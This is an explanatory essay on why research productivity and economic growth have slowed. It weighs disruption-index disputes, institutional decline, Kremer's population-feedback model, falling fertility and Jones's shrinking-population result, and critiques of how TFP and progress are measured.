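A flaw in the data produced at least some of the drop. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper a perfect score. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with perfect scores. A software bug had left them off the published histograms, but they still counted towards the averages. Most of them had no listed references. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100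 patents without listed references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Entries without listed references made up a larger share of the older records, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026, together with a reply. According to a statement from INSEAD, the business school where Michael Park works, he and his co-authors ran the critics' own statistical model on the critics' own data and found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also objected that a fifth of the works in those data were editorials, obituaries, children's books and other items that are not research. The critics had become more cautious, claiming in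 their published title only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. In *More nuanced view decline in scientific innovation*, a statement from VUB, their university in Brussels, Vincent Ginis says the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Petersen and colleagues, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), attribute part of the decline in disruptiveness to the growing volume of citations. The more references a paper lists, the more likely later papers are to cite one of them, which lowers the paper's score. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015 in Petersen and colleagues' reanalysis. Macher, Rutzer and Weder, in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), found that many patent citations were missing from the original data.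 After correcting for this, they found that disruption had risen in several areas of information technology.

Evidence for a decline extends beyond the 2023 paper. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report one. The list is not independent of the dispute, since Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors and many of the studies share databases. Some of the studies do not use citations. One examined the wording of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others measured how much new car models and mobile phones differed from existing ones. Exceptions include AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014. In October, Curry still described the dispute as not fully resolved (*Meta Morsels 3*, 2026).

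One study of 41 million papers found that the share scoring above zero on the CD index, a measure of how disruptive a paper is, fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Kortum's model of depletion predicts this pattern of a steady flow of breakthroughs from a rapidly growing number of researchers. But the same figures could arise if universities rewarded scientists for publishing more papers of less importance. The measured fall in research productivity does not depend on the CD index.

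### Whether institutions got worse

Some people accept that each researcher now achieves less, but blame the way societies organise research. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, is among the most prominent. In 2020 he and Cowen helped start Fast Grants, which paid for Covid-19 research and required only a very short application. When they surveyed the scientists they had funded, 78 per cent said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints.

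Southwood gives a longer account of what may have gone wrong. In the middle of the twentieth century, industrial laboratories did much of the most important research. Universities have since taken over a large part of it, and the teaching staff of American universities has grown from 80,000 in the 1930s to more than 1.5 million. Academics advance by publishing work that other academics cite, whether or not anyone can use it, and by some estimates grant applications take up nearly half of scientists' time. Established figures may also keep new ideas out. When eminent life scientists die unexpectedly, newcomers enter their fields and produce unusually influential research. City Journal's *How to accelerate science* similarly blames conformity, aversion to risk and growing bureaucracy.

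Ritter, writing in November 2026, treats institutional decline and ideas becoming harder to find as the two leading explanations for the slowdown in research productivity. He believes the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy favours institutional decline. He points out that Bloom and colleagues, despite their paper's title, mainly measured the slowdown and did not establish its cause. He does not think the slowdown makes research a poor investment. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that each dollar of federal research spending outside defence adds roughly 2 to 5 dollars to American output over three decades.

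Institutional decay does not fit the timing of the decline very well. Research productivity fell about five-fold between the 1930s and the 1960s, when the industrial laboratories that Southwood admires were at their height. It has also fallen among chip makers and Chinese firms, which do not depend on American university grants. Decay may still have worsened the decline since the 1970s, in which case reform could recover some of the loss. But if ideas also get harder to find, the faster growth would not last. A reform that doubled what every researcher achieves would have the same effect as doubling research effort. Growth would double at first, but technology would eventually be only about 25 per cent above the level it would otherwise have reached.

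### Harder ideas without stagnation

The writer Jason Crawford agrees that ideas get harder to find, but he denies that stagnation follows, because a growing number of researchers can make up for it. He also asks why growth was not fastest in prehistory, when every easy idea was still available, if depletion alone determines growth. Growth sped up for thousands of years while people were using up easy ideas, so any explanation of the recent slowdown has to include something that changed in the twentieth century.

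Crawford adds that technology itself helps people find ideas, through tools such as space telescopes, particle colliders and searchable archives of papers. Oil companies have stayed ahead of depletion in a similar way, by drilling deeper and surveying better as the shallow wells ran dry.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers the end of growth from falling research productivity alone. But it makes future growth depend on how fast research inputs can grow. In America, decades of rapid increases in those inputs did not stop TFP growth from slowing. Crawford acknowledges that population size will eventually limit the number of researchers.

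### Ideas that run out and ideas that only cost more

Gordon and Hammond compare ideas to fruit, which suggests a stock that people can exhaust. Crawford's argument assumes that ideas will remain available but take more resources to find. Kortum's model allows for either possibility, depending on how likely very good results are. The table gives the average best result after a given number of projects under three assumptions.

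| Projects tried | Results spread evenly from 0 to 10 | Chance of beating A is e^(−A) | Chance of beating A is 1/A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.999 | 9.8 | 29.2 |

When results cannot exceed 10, the room for improvement is finite, and after the first hundred projects more research achieves almost nothing. If the odds that a project's result exceeds A are e^(−A), there is no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in projects raises the best result by only about 2.3 points. Exponentially growing research then improves technology by the same amount each year, as in Philippon's account of TFP, so percentage growth declines. If the odds are 1/A³, each tenfold increase in projects multiplies the best result by about 2.15, so exponentially growing research can sustain a steady percentage growth rate.

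Research productivity falls under all three assumptions, so the fall alone cannot show whether ideas are running out. If technology were approaching a ceiling, β should rise. The low β for chips suggests that chip makers were not close to a ceiling for most of the period since 1971. There are too few data to tell whether the same is true of the whole economy.

Even without a ceiling, depletion implies that growth will keep slowing unless research expands quickly. If technology is growing at 1.5 per cent a year, β is 3.1 and the number of researchers stops rising, the growth rate halves in about 22 years and falls to a quarter in about 65. Technology takes some 160 years to double. Sustaining 3 per cent growth would require research effort to grow by 9.3 per cent a year, doubling every seven and a half years. A country could manage that for a while by moving people into research, but not indefinitely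 unless machines also did research.

A new field with plenty of easy ideas could also speed up growth, as electricity did. Its easy ideas would eventually run out too, so growth would stay high only if other new fields kept opening up. If the total stock of ideas is finite, even an enormous expansion of research would only make growth end sooner.

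## The view that growth stopped accelerating because population stopped following output

Several growth economists think that growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell. For most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who might then find ways to raise output further. From about 1880, birth rates fell in the richer countries, and more output no longer led to more people. On this view, research productivity fell both before and after this change, but before it the number of people looking for ideas rose fast enough to outweigh the fall.

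### How output used to produce researchers

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a short model of this loop. Output depends on technology (A), people and land:

output = A × people^(1−θ) × land^θ

Here θ (theta) is land's share of output, roughly the part that goes to landowners as rent. The supply of land is fixed, so a larger population has less land per person. If the amount of land is set at one, income per person is A × people^(−θ), which falls as population grows.

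Kremer then assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population adjusts to income. When income is above subsistence, population grows until crowding on the land brings income back down. With income held at subsistence, population depends only on technology:

people ∝ A^(1/θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If θ is one-third, doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people, because an eight-fold rise in population halves what each person can produce from the land.

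If a constant share of people look for ideas, research effort rises in proportion to population. Putting this into the idea production function, in which technology grows at S^λ ÷ A^β, gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/θ − β)

Better technology supports more researchers, which raises growth with an exponent of λ/θ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which lowers growth with an exponent of β. Growth accelerates if λ/θ is larger than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research (r = λ/β) are larger than θ.

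Suppose λ is one and θ is one-third, so doubling technology brings eight times as many researchers. If β is 2, each researcher adds a quarter as much to growth as before, and the growth rate doubles. If β is 4, each adds a sixteenth as much, and the growth rate halves. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with accelerating growth, as long as population responds strongly enough.

### The evidence from population history

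Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population since one million BCE. If technology limits population and population drives technology, larger populations should grow faster. World population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600. By the 1960s it was growing at 2 per cent a year. In Kremer's main regression, growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results, though all estimates for the distant past are rough.

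A rising growth rate could have another cause, such as inventions that make further inventions easier whatever the population. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World off from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have been the most advanced when Europeans arrived.

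| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The regions ranked in exactly the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

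But five regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Davidson notes that Eurasia probably started with better plants and animals for farming than Australia, which might by itself explain why Australians did not take up agriculture. The model also gets some magnitudes wrong. When Kremer calibrated it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated figure.

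### Whether land's share was small enough

Growth accelerates in this model only if r is larger than land's share. With the published β of 3.1 and λ equal to one, r is about 0.32, so land's share must have been below 0.32. (The working paper's β of 3.4 would put the limit at 0.29.)

Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate of land's share. Landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the harvest, and even very poor economies produced clothing, shelter and processed food, which need less land. If the share had been exactly one-third, growth would have slowed very slightly as population rose.

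But the one-third figure comes from the version of Kremer's model without capital. When he includes capital (tools, buildings and livestock), he uses shares of 0.1 for land, 0.3 for capital and 0.6 for labour. Only land's share matters for the test, because a larger population can make more ploughs but not more land. The condition holds easily at 0.1, but Kremer offers that figure as an illustration, not as a measurement of any pre-industrial economy.

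One way to judge these values is to calculate how much technology must have improved to support past population growth. World population rose 180-fold between 5000 BCE and 1800, from 5 million to 900 million. The table below shows the required improvement for several land shares, along with the effect of doubling the population on its growth rate. To calculate that effect, we rewrite the model in terms of population, whose growth rate is proportional to people^(λ − βθ).

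| Land's share (θ) | Change in the growth rate when population doubles | Rise in technology needed for a 180-fold rise in population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +61% | 1.7-fold |
| 0.2 | +30% | 2.8-fold |
| 0.3 | +5% | 4.7-fold |
| 1/3 | −2% | 5.6-fold |
| 0.5 | −32% | 13-fold |

A land share of 0.1 gives strong acceleration but also implies that technology improved by only about 70 per cent in nearly seven thousand years. That seems low for a period that includes writing, iron and the printing press. Larger land shares allow for more technical progress but leave little or no acceleration.

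None of these rows matches Kremer's data, in which growth roughly doubled whenever population doubled. Matching Roodman's fit to world output, in which growth accelerates less, would require a land share of about 0.15. With modern returns to research, population feedback can therefore explain some of the historical acceleration but probably not all of it. The share of people working on new ideas may also have risen. In a 2001 model by Charles Jones, which Davidson describes, such a rise helps cause the industrial revolution.

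The figure for r is also uncertain. It comes from American data since the 1930s, and returns may have been higher during the Industrial Revolution. The estimate by Erdil and colleagues ranges from about 0.13 to 0.37. All of that range is above a land share of 0.1, but most of it is below one-third, so the uncertainty about land's share matters more here than the uncertainty about r.

Kremer's own estimates imply a much higher r of 2. He divided technology growth of 2 per cent a year in the leading economies by population growth of 1 per cent. But research effort has grown several times faster than population, because a rising share of people and money has gone into research. Dividing by the growth of research effort instead gives an r close to 0.3.

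If land's share was around one-third, growth before the industrial revolution would have been roughly constant, which the uncertain early data do not rule out. The speed-up would then need another cause, such as a single structural change around 1800. The later effect of the demographic transition does not depend on land's share, because the condition on that share applies only while population follows output.

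### How faster growth broke the link

The loop between output and population could not last, because people can only have children so fast. While technology improved slowly, population grew fast enough to keep incomes low. As growth sped up, technology improved faster than population could grow, and income per person began to rise. Kremer assumes that population growth first rises with income, because fewer people die, and then falls, because parents have fewer children. In his model, accelerating growth therefore eventually raises incomes enough to slow population growth, which ends the feedback that caused the acceleration.

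Kremer draws on several explanations for why richer parents have fewer children. When wages are higher, parents give up more income by spending time on childcare, especially as women's pay rises. Parents may also prefer to educate a few children well, or depend less on their children for support in old age. In Jones's 2001 model, fertility falls once income is high enough. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, fertility falls when technology improves quickly, so faster economic growth slows population growth, which in turn restrains economic growth.

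Once population no longer responds to output, research effort grows at a rate that the economy does not determine, and the steady-growth rule of semi-endogenous theory applies:

growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of research effort

If technology grows faster than this, A^β rises faster than S^λ and growth slows, and if it grows more slowly, growth speeds up. For any β above zero, the growth rate therefore settles at a steady level instead of rising without limit. The smaller β is, the higher that steady rate.

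Davidson argues that the demographic transition ended the long acceleration, rather than steeper diminishing returns. In the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output, even with returns diminishing as steeply as Bloom and colleagues found. The transition would still have stopped the acceleration in these models if returns had diminished much less steeply.

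His argument is convincing about the very long run, but steep diminishing returns still mattered for the century that economists can observe. American research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year after the 1930s. With β at 0.6, the value in Kremer's own fit, and λ at one, technology growth would have risen for decades towards 7 per cent a year. With β at 3.1, the same growth in effort supports only 1.4 per cent. Depletion explains why such a large expansion of research did not raise growth even temporarily, though the demographic transition explains why growth could not keep accelerating forever.

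Growth may not settle down smoothly if returns diminish steeply enough. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds the gradual loss of old knowledge to a model of this kind. When existing knowledge makes new ideas very hard to find, the stock of knowledge can grow until it decays faster than researchers replace it, then shrink until ideas become easier to find and it recovers. Le Van and colleagues describe the parameter values that produce these cycles as a stress test, not an estimate for any real economy. Average growth in their model still depends on population growth.

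### Whether the dates fit

Davidson dates the transition to about 1880 and the start of steady growth in the leading countries to about 1900. A short delay makes sense, since a child born in 1880 would not have started work as an engineer until after 1900.

Incomes in Western Europe and the United States grew by 1.94 per cent a year in the twentieth century, up from 1.24 per cent in the nineteenth. Kremer's model predicts this increase, so it isn't evidence against the theory. After the demographic transition, better technology could raise incomes instead of mostly feeding more people, as it had before. Technology growth also probably keeps rising for a time after fertility falls, because earlier population growth has already increased the number of potential inventors.

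World population growth is harder to reconcile with these dates. By Kremer's figures, it rose from 0.8 per cent a year around 1900 to 2.0 per cent in the 1960s, so it more than doubled after the link had supposedly broken. If everyone in the world had been equally likely to add to technology, the acceleration should have continued well into the twentieth century. The theory works only if the relevant population is that of the countries doing the research, where fertility had fallen. That is a reasonable assumption for most of the century, when few people in China, India or Africa had access to a laboratory.

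This view fits the slowdown of the 1970s less well. Kremer suggested that slower population growth after the Second World War might help to explain it. But people born in the 1960s, when world population growth peaked, did not start their careers until the 1980s or later, and in the United States the large generation born just after the war was entering the workforce in the 1970s. In the model, technology growth also responds gradually to a change in research effort. When effort grows at about 4 per cent a year, technology growth takes some 16 years to close half the gap to its new steady rate. The drop after 1973 was too sudden for this and needs another explanation. Gordon's account of exhausted inventions fits it better.

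### Growth from schooling and a larger share of researchers

Steady growth after 1900 also needs explaining, because population growth alone was far too slow to produce it. With r at 0.32, a population growing by 1 per cent a year supports technology growth of only about 0.3 per cent. American research effort grew by more than 4 per cent a year because the share of people and resources devoted to research kept rising.

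For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* reports that Charles Jones attributes about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s to "transition dynamics". These are gains from changes that must eventually stop, such as longer schooling and the rising share of people in research. A country can double the average time its people spend in education, but it cannot keep doubling it, because they would have no years left to work.

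The same limit applies to research. If population grows by 1 per cent a year and research effort by 4.3 per cent, research effort per person doubles about every 21 years. At that rate, researchers would go from 1 per cent of the population to all of it in about 140 years. The rise would have to stop much sooner, because other work, such as growing food and caring for the sick, also needs people.

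Only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 per cent remain once the temporary gains end, which matches the figure for a population growing by 1 per cent. The match does not independently confirm that figure, because Jones also uses returns to research of about one-third. The split would be different if r were much higher.

Jones's accounting also offers a different explanation for the steady growth of the last century. Davidson thinks it about 75 per cent likely that population growth ultimately explains the recent exponential growth in incomes. If Jones is right, population growth directly contributed only a small part of that growth, which stayed near 2 per cent because several temporary gains happened to add up to roughly that amount. Davidson allows for this and suggests that the recent period may be a transition from accelerating to slowing growth rather than a lasting steady state.

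Technology growth would fall slowly. Suppose research effort has been growing by 4.3 per cent a year and technology at the matching rate of 1.4 per cent. If the growth of effort then drops to 1 per cent, technology growth falls to about 0.8 per cent after 25 years, 0.6 per cent after 50 and 0.45 per cent after a century, and eventually approaches 0.3 per cent. During the first decades, people would find the decline hard to distinguish from a run of bad luck.

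### What happens if population shrinks

World population will probably grow more slowly than even 1 per cent a year. The United Nations (2024) expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and then to fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. That is average growth of less than 0.4 per cent a year until the peak. If research effort grew at the same rate, technology would eventually grow by only about 0.1 per cent a year.

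Forecasters have repeatedly revised these numbers down. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak before 2100 at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. According to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, more than two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below the level that keeps a population constant. World population is still growing mostly because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children.

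An August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), argues that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026 for the first time in history. Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that the two economists expect population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), gives their figure for the peak as 9.0 billion.

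Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also find that most of the fall in birth rates has come from countries that are not rich, and from women with less money and schooling. This complicates the simple version of the theory, in which people have fewer children because they have become rich. They suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, at almost any income. If so, slower economic growth would not bring birth rates back up, even though it would in a model where fertility depends only on income.

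A permanently shrinking population has more serious consequences than a small one. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works them out by letting the number of people fall at a constant rate η (eta). If technology now grows at a rate g, it approaches a ceiling:

final technology ÷ present technology = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

If the population stays constant, people keep finding ideas forever, although more and more slowly, so income has no upper limit. If it instead falls by 1 per cent a year, all the future years that people will live add up to only 100 years at today's population. Total future research is then finite, and so is the technology it produces.

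With β at 3, λ at one, and both g and η at 1 per cent, technology stops at about 1.6 times its present level. With Jones's alternative values of 2 for β and three-quarters for λ, it stops at about 1.9 times. Even in Romer's model, where ideas do not get harder to find, it reaches only 2.7 times its present level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

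Jones says technology takes 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling. His formula gives those figures when the population falls by 0.5 per cent a year, and about 49 to 73 years when it falls by 1 per cent.

Fewer people would also inherit more machines and buildings each, but Jones points out that this would offset the loss of ideas only if population fell faster than capital wears out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent a year or less, while capital loses 3 to 5 per cent or more of its value a year, so people would have time to let the surplus wear out.

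Population decline may not be permanent, however. Groups with large families make up a growing share of each generation if their children also have large families. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, which has had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. He also shows that population and incomes could rise together in a society that considered the benefits of new ideas when choosing family size. But if the society waits too long to do this, its population may keep shrinking even under the best policy from then on. These results concern centuries, and fertility forecasts that far ahead have little value.

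### New researchers in China, India and elsewhere

Research can expand for a long time without any growth in world population, because most people have never had a realistic chance of becoming researchers. Jones calls bringing such people into research "finding new Einsteins", referring to talented people in China and India and to women whom social barriers kept out of science. New ideas spread across borders, so Americans benefit from a discovery in Bangalore much as they do from one in Boston.

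If these new entrants quadruple the world's research effort over 50 years and the effort then stops growing, technology would eventually be about 56 per cent higher than without them, with r at 0.32. If the whole gain arrived within the 50 years, it would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, or nearly two-thirds of the recent American rate of TFP growth. Some of the gain would arrive later, since technology takes time to respond.

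This could keep growth close to its recent rate for several decades, and it is the best reason to doubt that a slowdown must come soon. Like longer schooling, though, it can happen only once. The pool of new talent is also starting to shrink. In the 2019 United Nations data that Jones used, fertility in China was already down to 1.7 children per woman, and India's had been falling steeply. If recent estimates of fertility in poorer countries are right, many of the potential researchers this argument relies on will not be born.

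Steady growth in research effort would bring steady economic growth, not acceleration. For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers has to rise faster and faster, which happened in the past because higher output led to a larger population and so to more researchers. Without that link, the theory predicts that growth will slowly decline as schooling, the share of people in research and the supply of new talent reach their limits. In 2021, Davidson gave a 65 per cent chance that growth in world income per person would fall below 1.5 per cent a year this century if nobody developed AI able to replace human workers.

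Under the theory, the link between output and population could return. Besides AI that does research, Davidson lists artificial wombs, genetic engineering, computer emulations of human brains and a widespread wish for larger families as things that could restore it. If an economy could turn extra output into extra researchers, and if land and other inputs that nobody can expand took a tenth of output, an r of 0.32 would be high enough for growth to accelerate again. In the model, each doubling of the workforce would then raise the growth rate by about 60 per cent, even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

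## The view that the fall is an artefact of measurement

The explanations so far depend on the measured fall in research productivity being real, but critics have challenged the measurements. Official statistics may undercount progress, a constant percentage gain may be an unreasonable standard, and the growing number of researchers may overstate how much talent has gone into research.

### Whether official statistics miss progress

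Any progress missing from the output figures is also missing from TFP. Statisticians measure output by dividing spending by a price index. If a new telephone costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, but the index treats the two as the same product, measured output doesn't include the improvement. A free search engine has no price, so its value to users hardly appears in the figures.

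Products that go off the market cause a similar error. Statisticians often assume that the price of a vanished product would have moved in line with the prices of products still on sale. But a product often vanishes because a better or cheaper one has replaced it, so this assumption overstates inflation and understates growth. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion et al., 2019) estimated that this error hid roughly half a percentage point of American growth a year between 1983 and 2013.

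Half a point is a lot when recorded TFP grows by only 1 or 2 per cent a year. But if statisticians miss half a point a year in every decade, true growth was always higher than recorded growth and slowed by the same amount. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has become worse. Aghion and his co-authors found that the missing growth rose only slightly after 2005, by far less than recorded growth fell.

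The Chicago economist Chad Syverson tested whether other kinds of mismeasurement could explain that slowdown. Output per hour in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015. Syverson calculated that without the slowdown, annual American output would have been at least 3 trillion dollars higher by 2015, or about 9,200 dollars per person. Estimates of the internet's value to its users are far smaller.

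Syverson (2017) reports in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* that productivity slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how much information technology they produced or used. If unrecorded digital progress were the cause, the slowdown should have been largest in the countries that produce or use the most. Measured national income has also exceeded measured national output since 2004. This could happen if firms were paying people to make things that they then gave away, because the wages would count as income but the products would not count as output. But Syverson found that the gap opened before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not from wages.

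Tyler Cowen's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (Marginal Revolution, 2016) compares the size of the slowdown with the size of the digital economy. The slowdown left American output about 15 per cent lower than it would have been, while digital industries made up only 7.7 per cent of the economy in 2004. To fill the gap, these industries' unrecorded output would have to be about twice their recorded output in 2004.

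Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, agree that official figures understate how quickly computer hardware improved. But American firms made more of this hardware in the United States between 1995 and 2004 than they did later, so correcting the error raises growth most in the years when it was already fast and makes the slowdown in output per hour look worse. The correction changes TFP less, because better computers add to firms' capital as well as to output. Byrne and colleagues also argue that smartphones and social networks mainly improve people's free time, which TFP was never meant to measure.

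These tests cover only the slowdown after 2004, but research productivity has been falling since the 1930s. Statistics from the earlier decades had gaps too, missing benefits from radio and television, which were free to anyone with a set, and from cheap antibiotics that saved many lives. If the gaps were as large then as now, correcting them would not change the trend.

Even a growing undercount could explain only a small part of the fall, because most of the fall comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. Suppose measured TFP growth slowed 1.8-fold, from 2 per cent a year in the 1930s to 1.1 per cent in the 2000s, and that statisticians missed nothing in the 1930s but half a percentage point a year in the 2000s. True growth would then have slowed only to 1.6 per cent, and research productivity would have fallen about 29-fold instead of 41-fold.

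Undercounting matters more for the question of whether growth has slowed. Adding half a percentage point would raise recent growth in American incomes from 1.4 per cent to nearly the old average of 2 per cent, provided the earlier figures needed no such correction. Growth would then be steadier than it appears. For actual growth to have accelerated, the undercount must have grown by more than recorded growth fell, and neither Syverson nor Byrne and colleagues found any sign of that.

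### Entirely new technologies

The writer Alexey Guzey and his co-author E. Rischel reject TFP altogether, declaring in the title of their 2021 critique of Bloom and colleagues that it "should never be used as a measure of innovation". TFP does change for reasons that have little to do with technology. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who traces part of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and to workers moving around the country less.

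Guzey and Rischel also object to the case studies. They argue that progress comes mainly from creating new kinds of technology, which a study that follows one technology for decades cannot detect. After engineers invented the car, people no longer needed to breed faster horses, and the telephone and the internet made many journeys unnecessary. Bloom and colleagues needed long records, so they could study only old technologies, which might have been running out of easy improvements.

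The choice of measure can also hide progress within a field. Henry Kressel, whose essay appears in the same OECD volume as Clancy's, makes much the same point as Southwood about chips. He adds that much of the industry's research now goes into using less energy, and he considers overall progress robust.

Clancy answers Guzey and Rischel with two of the measures that Bloom and colleagues used. The first, years of life saved, includes the benefits of every kind of treatment as medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy, gene therapy and mRNA vaccines. Each additional year of life still takes more research than it used to. The second is the growth of companies, which can make money from a new kind of product as easily as from a better version of an old one. They too need more and more research to achieve the same percentage growth.

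The medical evidence is a good reply, although it covers only cancer and heart disease. The company evidence is weaker because a firm's sales depend on many things besides its inventions.

Some researchers measure progress by major discoveries rather than by TFP or single technologies. Cauwels and Sornette (2020), whose work Clancy reviews, took the names of important physicists and life scientists from two reference books. The number of these scientists relative to the population rose from 1750 until about 1950 and then fell. Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of discoveries that had won Nobel prizes. Among discoveries made since the 1940s, the scientists did not clearly favour the more recent ones. The number of scientists has grown enormously, so if the importance of discoveries has only stayed constant, each scientist now contributes less.

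But historians may take decades to recognise an important discovery, and prize committees and reference books favour individuals over the large teams that now do much of the research. These counts show a trend in the same direction as the economic data, but they cannot confirm its size. Guzey's criticism most weakens the precise estimate of β. If TFP growth slowed partly because people moved house less often, some of the apparent difficulty of finding ideas has another cause, and the estimate of 3.1 is too high.

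### Percentage gains and absolute gains

The economist Brad DeLong questions the benchmark more than the data. In his comment for Equitable Growth, he accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if one expects a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth, but asks "why should that be the benchmark?" Bloom and colleagues partly agree, as shown by the more accurate title they suggest for their paper.

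By Clancy's figures, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from around 100 bushels to almost 150. The annual growth rate of yields therefore fell from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. Research productivity fell by a third if it is measured by this growth rate, but did not fall if it is measured by the number of bushels added each year.

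Clancy notes that the real calculation is less simple. Research on corn itself grew quickly, and in Bloom and colleagues' data its productivity fell on either definition. The table below converts their results from percentage gains to absolute ones. If technology triples, a 1 per cent gain is three times as large in absolute terms, so the absolute measure falls by a factor one third as large.

| Case | Rise in technology | Percentage gain per unit of research | Absolute gain per unit of research |
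|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1930s–2000s | about 3-fold | down 41-fold | down about 14-fold |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | about 1.7-fold | down 52-fold | down about 30-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | about 1.7-fold | down 12-fold | down about 7-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | about 2 million-fold | down 18-fold | up over 100,000-fold |

For the economy and for corn, the absolute standard makes the decline smaller but still large. For chips, it turns the decline into a rise, because adding 1 per cent to a modern chip means adding far more transistors than an entire 1971 chip contained. Few people would conclude that a chip engineer today is 100,000 times as productive as one in 1971, so absolute gains are not obviously the fairer standard. Bloom and colleagues already used absolute measures for medicine, and they found large falls there too.

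With λ equal to one, the percentage gain per researcher is proportional to A^(−β). Multiplying it by A gives the absolute gain:

absolute gain per researcher ∝ A^(1−β)

Research productivity falls by the percentage standard whenever β is above zero, and by the absolute standard only when β is above one. β is 3.1 for the American economy, well above both thresholds, and 0.2 for chips, where research productivity falls only by the percentage standard. Switching standards does not change β, so it does not change any forecast made with the equation.

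DeLong adds that an innovation does less for people's well-being when they are already rich. An extra 1,000 dollars a year probably means more to someone who earns 20,000 than to someone who earns 80,000. This explains why new inventions may seem less impressive than old ones, but it is also a reason to keep the percentage standard. If richer people need larger gains to notice any difference, a constant absolute gain is worth less and less to people as their incomes rise.

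### Growth by constant amounts

Hammond's argument against explosive growth relied on Philippon's finding that TFP rises by a constant amount each year. If that is right, constant percentage growth is a poor description of the past as well as a demanding standard. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds no evidence that the yearly increases get larger as TFP rises. His statistical tests favour the additive model even when he assumes at the outset that it is unlikely, and, unlike the exponential model, it gives useful long-term forecasts. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, it also fits better in every country for which he could obtain TFP data.

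Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before. If American TFP has gained 2.5 per cent of its 1947 level every year, its first doubling took 40 years, the next takes 80 and the one after that 160. In Roodman's model of the long record, by contrast, each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before.

Income per person grows faster than TFP because firms invest in more capital as technology improves. If capital earns a third of all income, income per person eventually grows about one and a half times as fast as TFP. It therefore rises by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth rate still declines.

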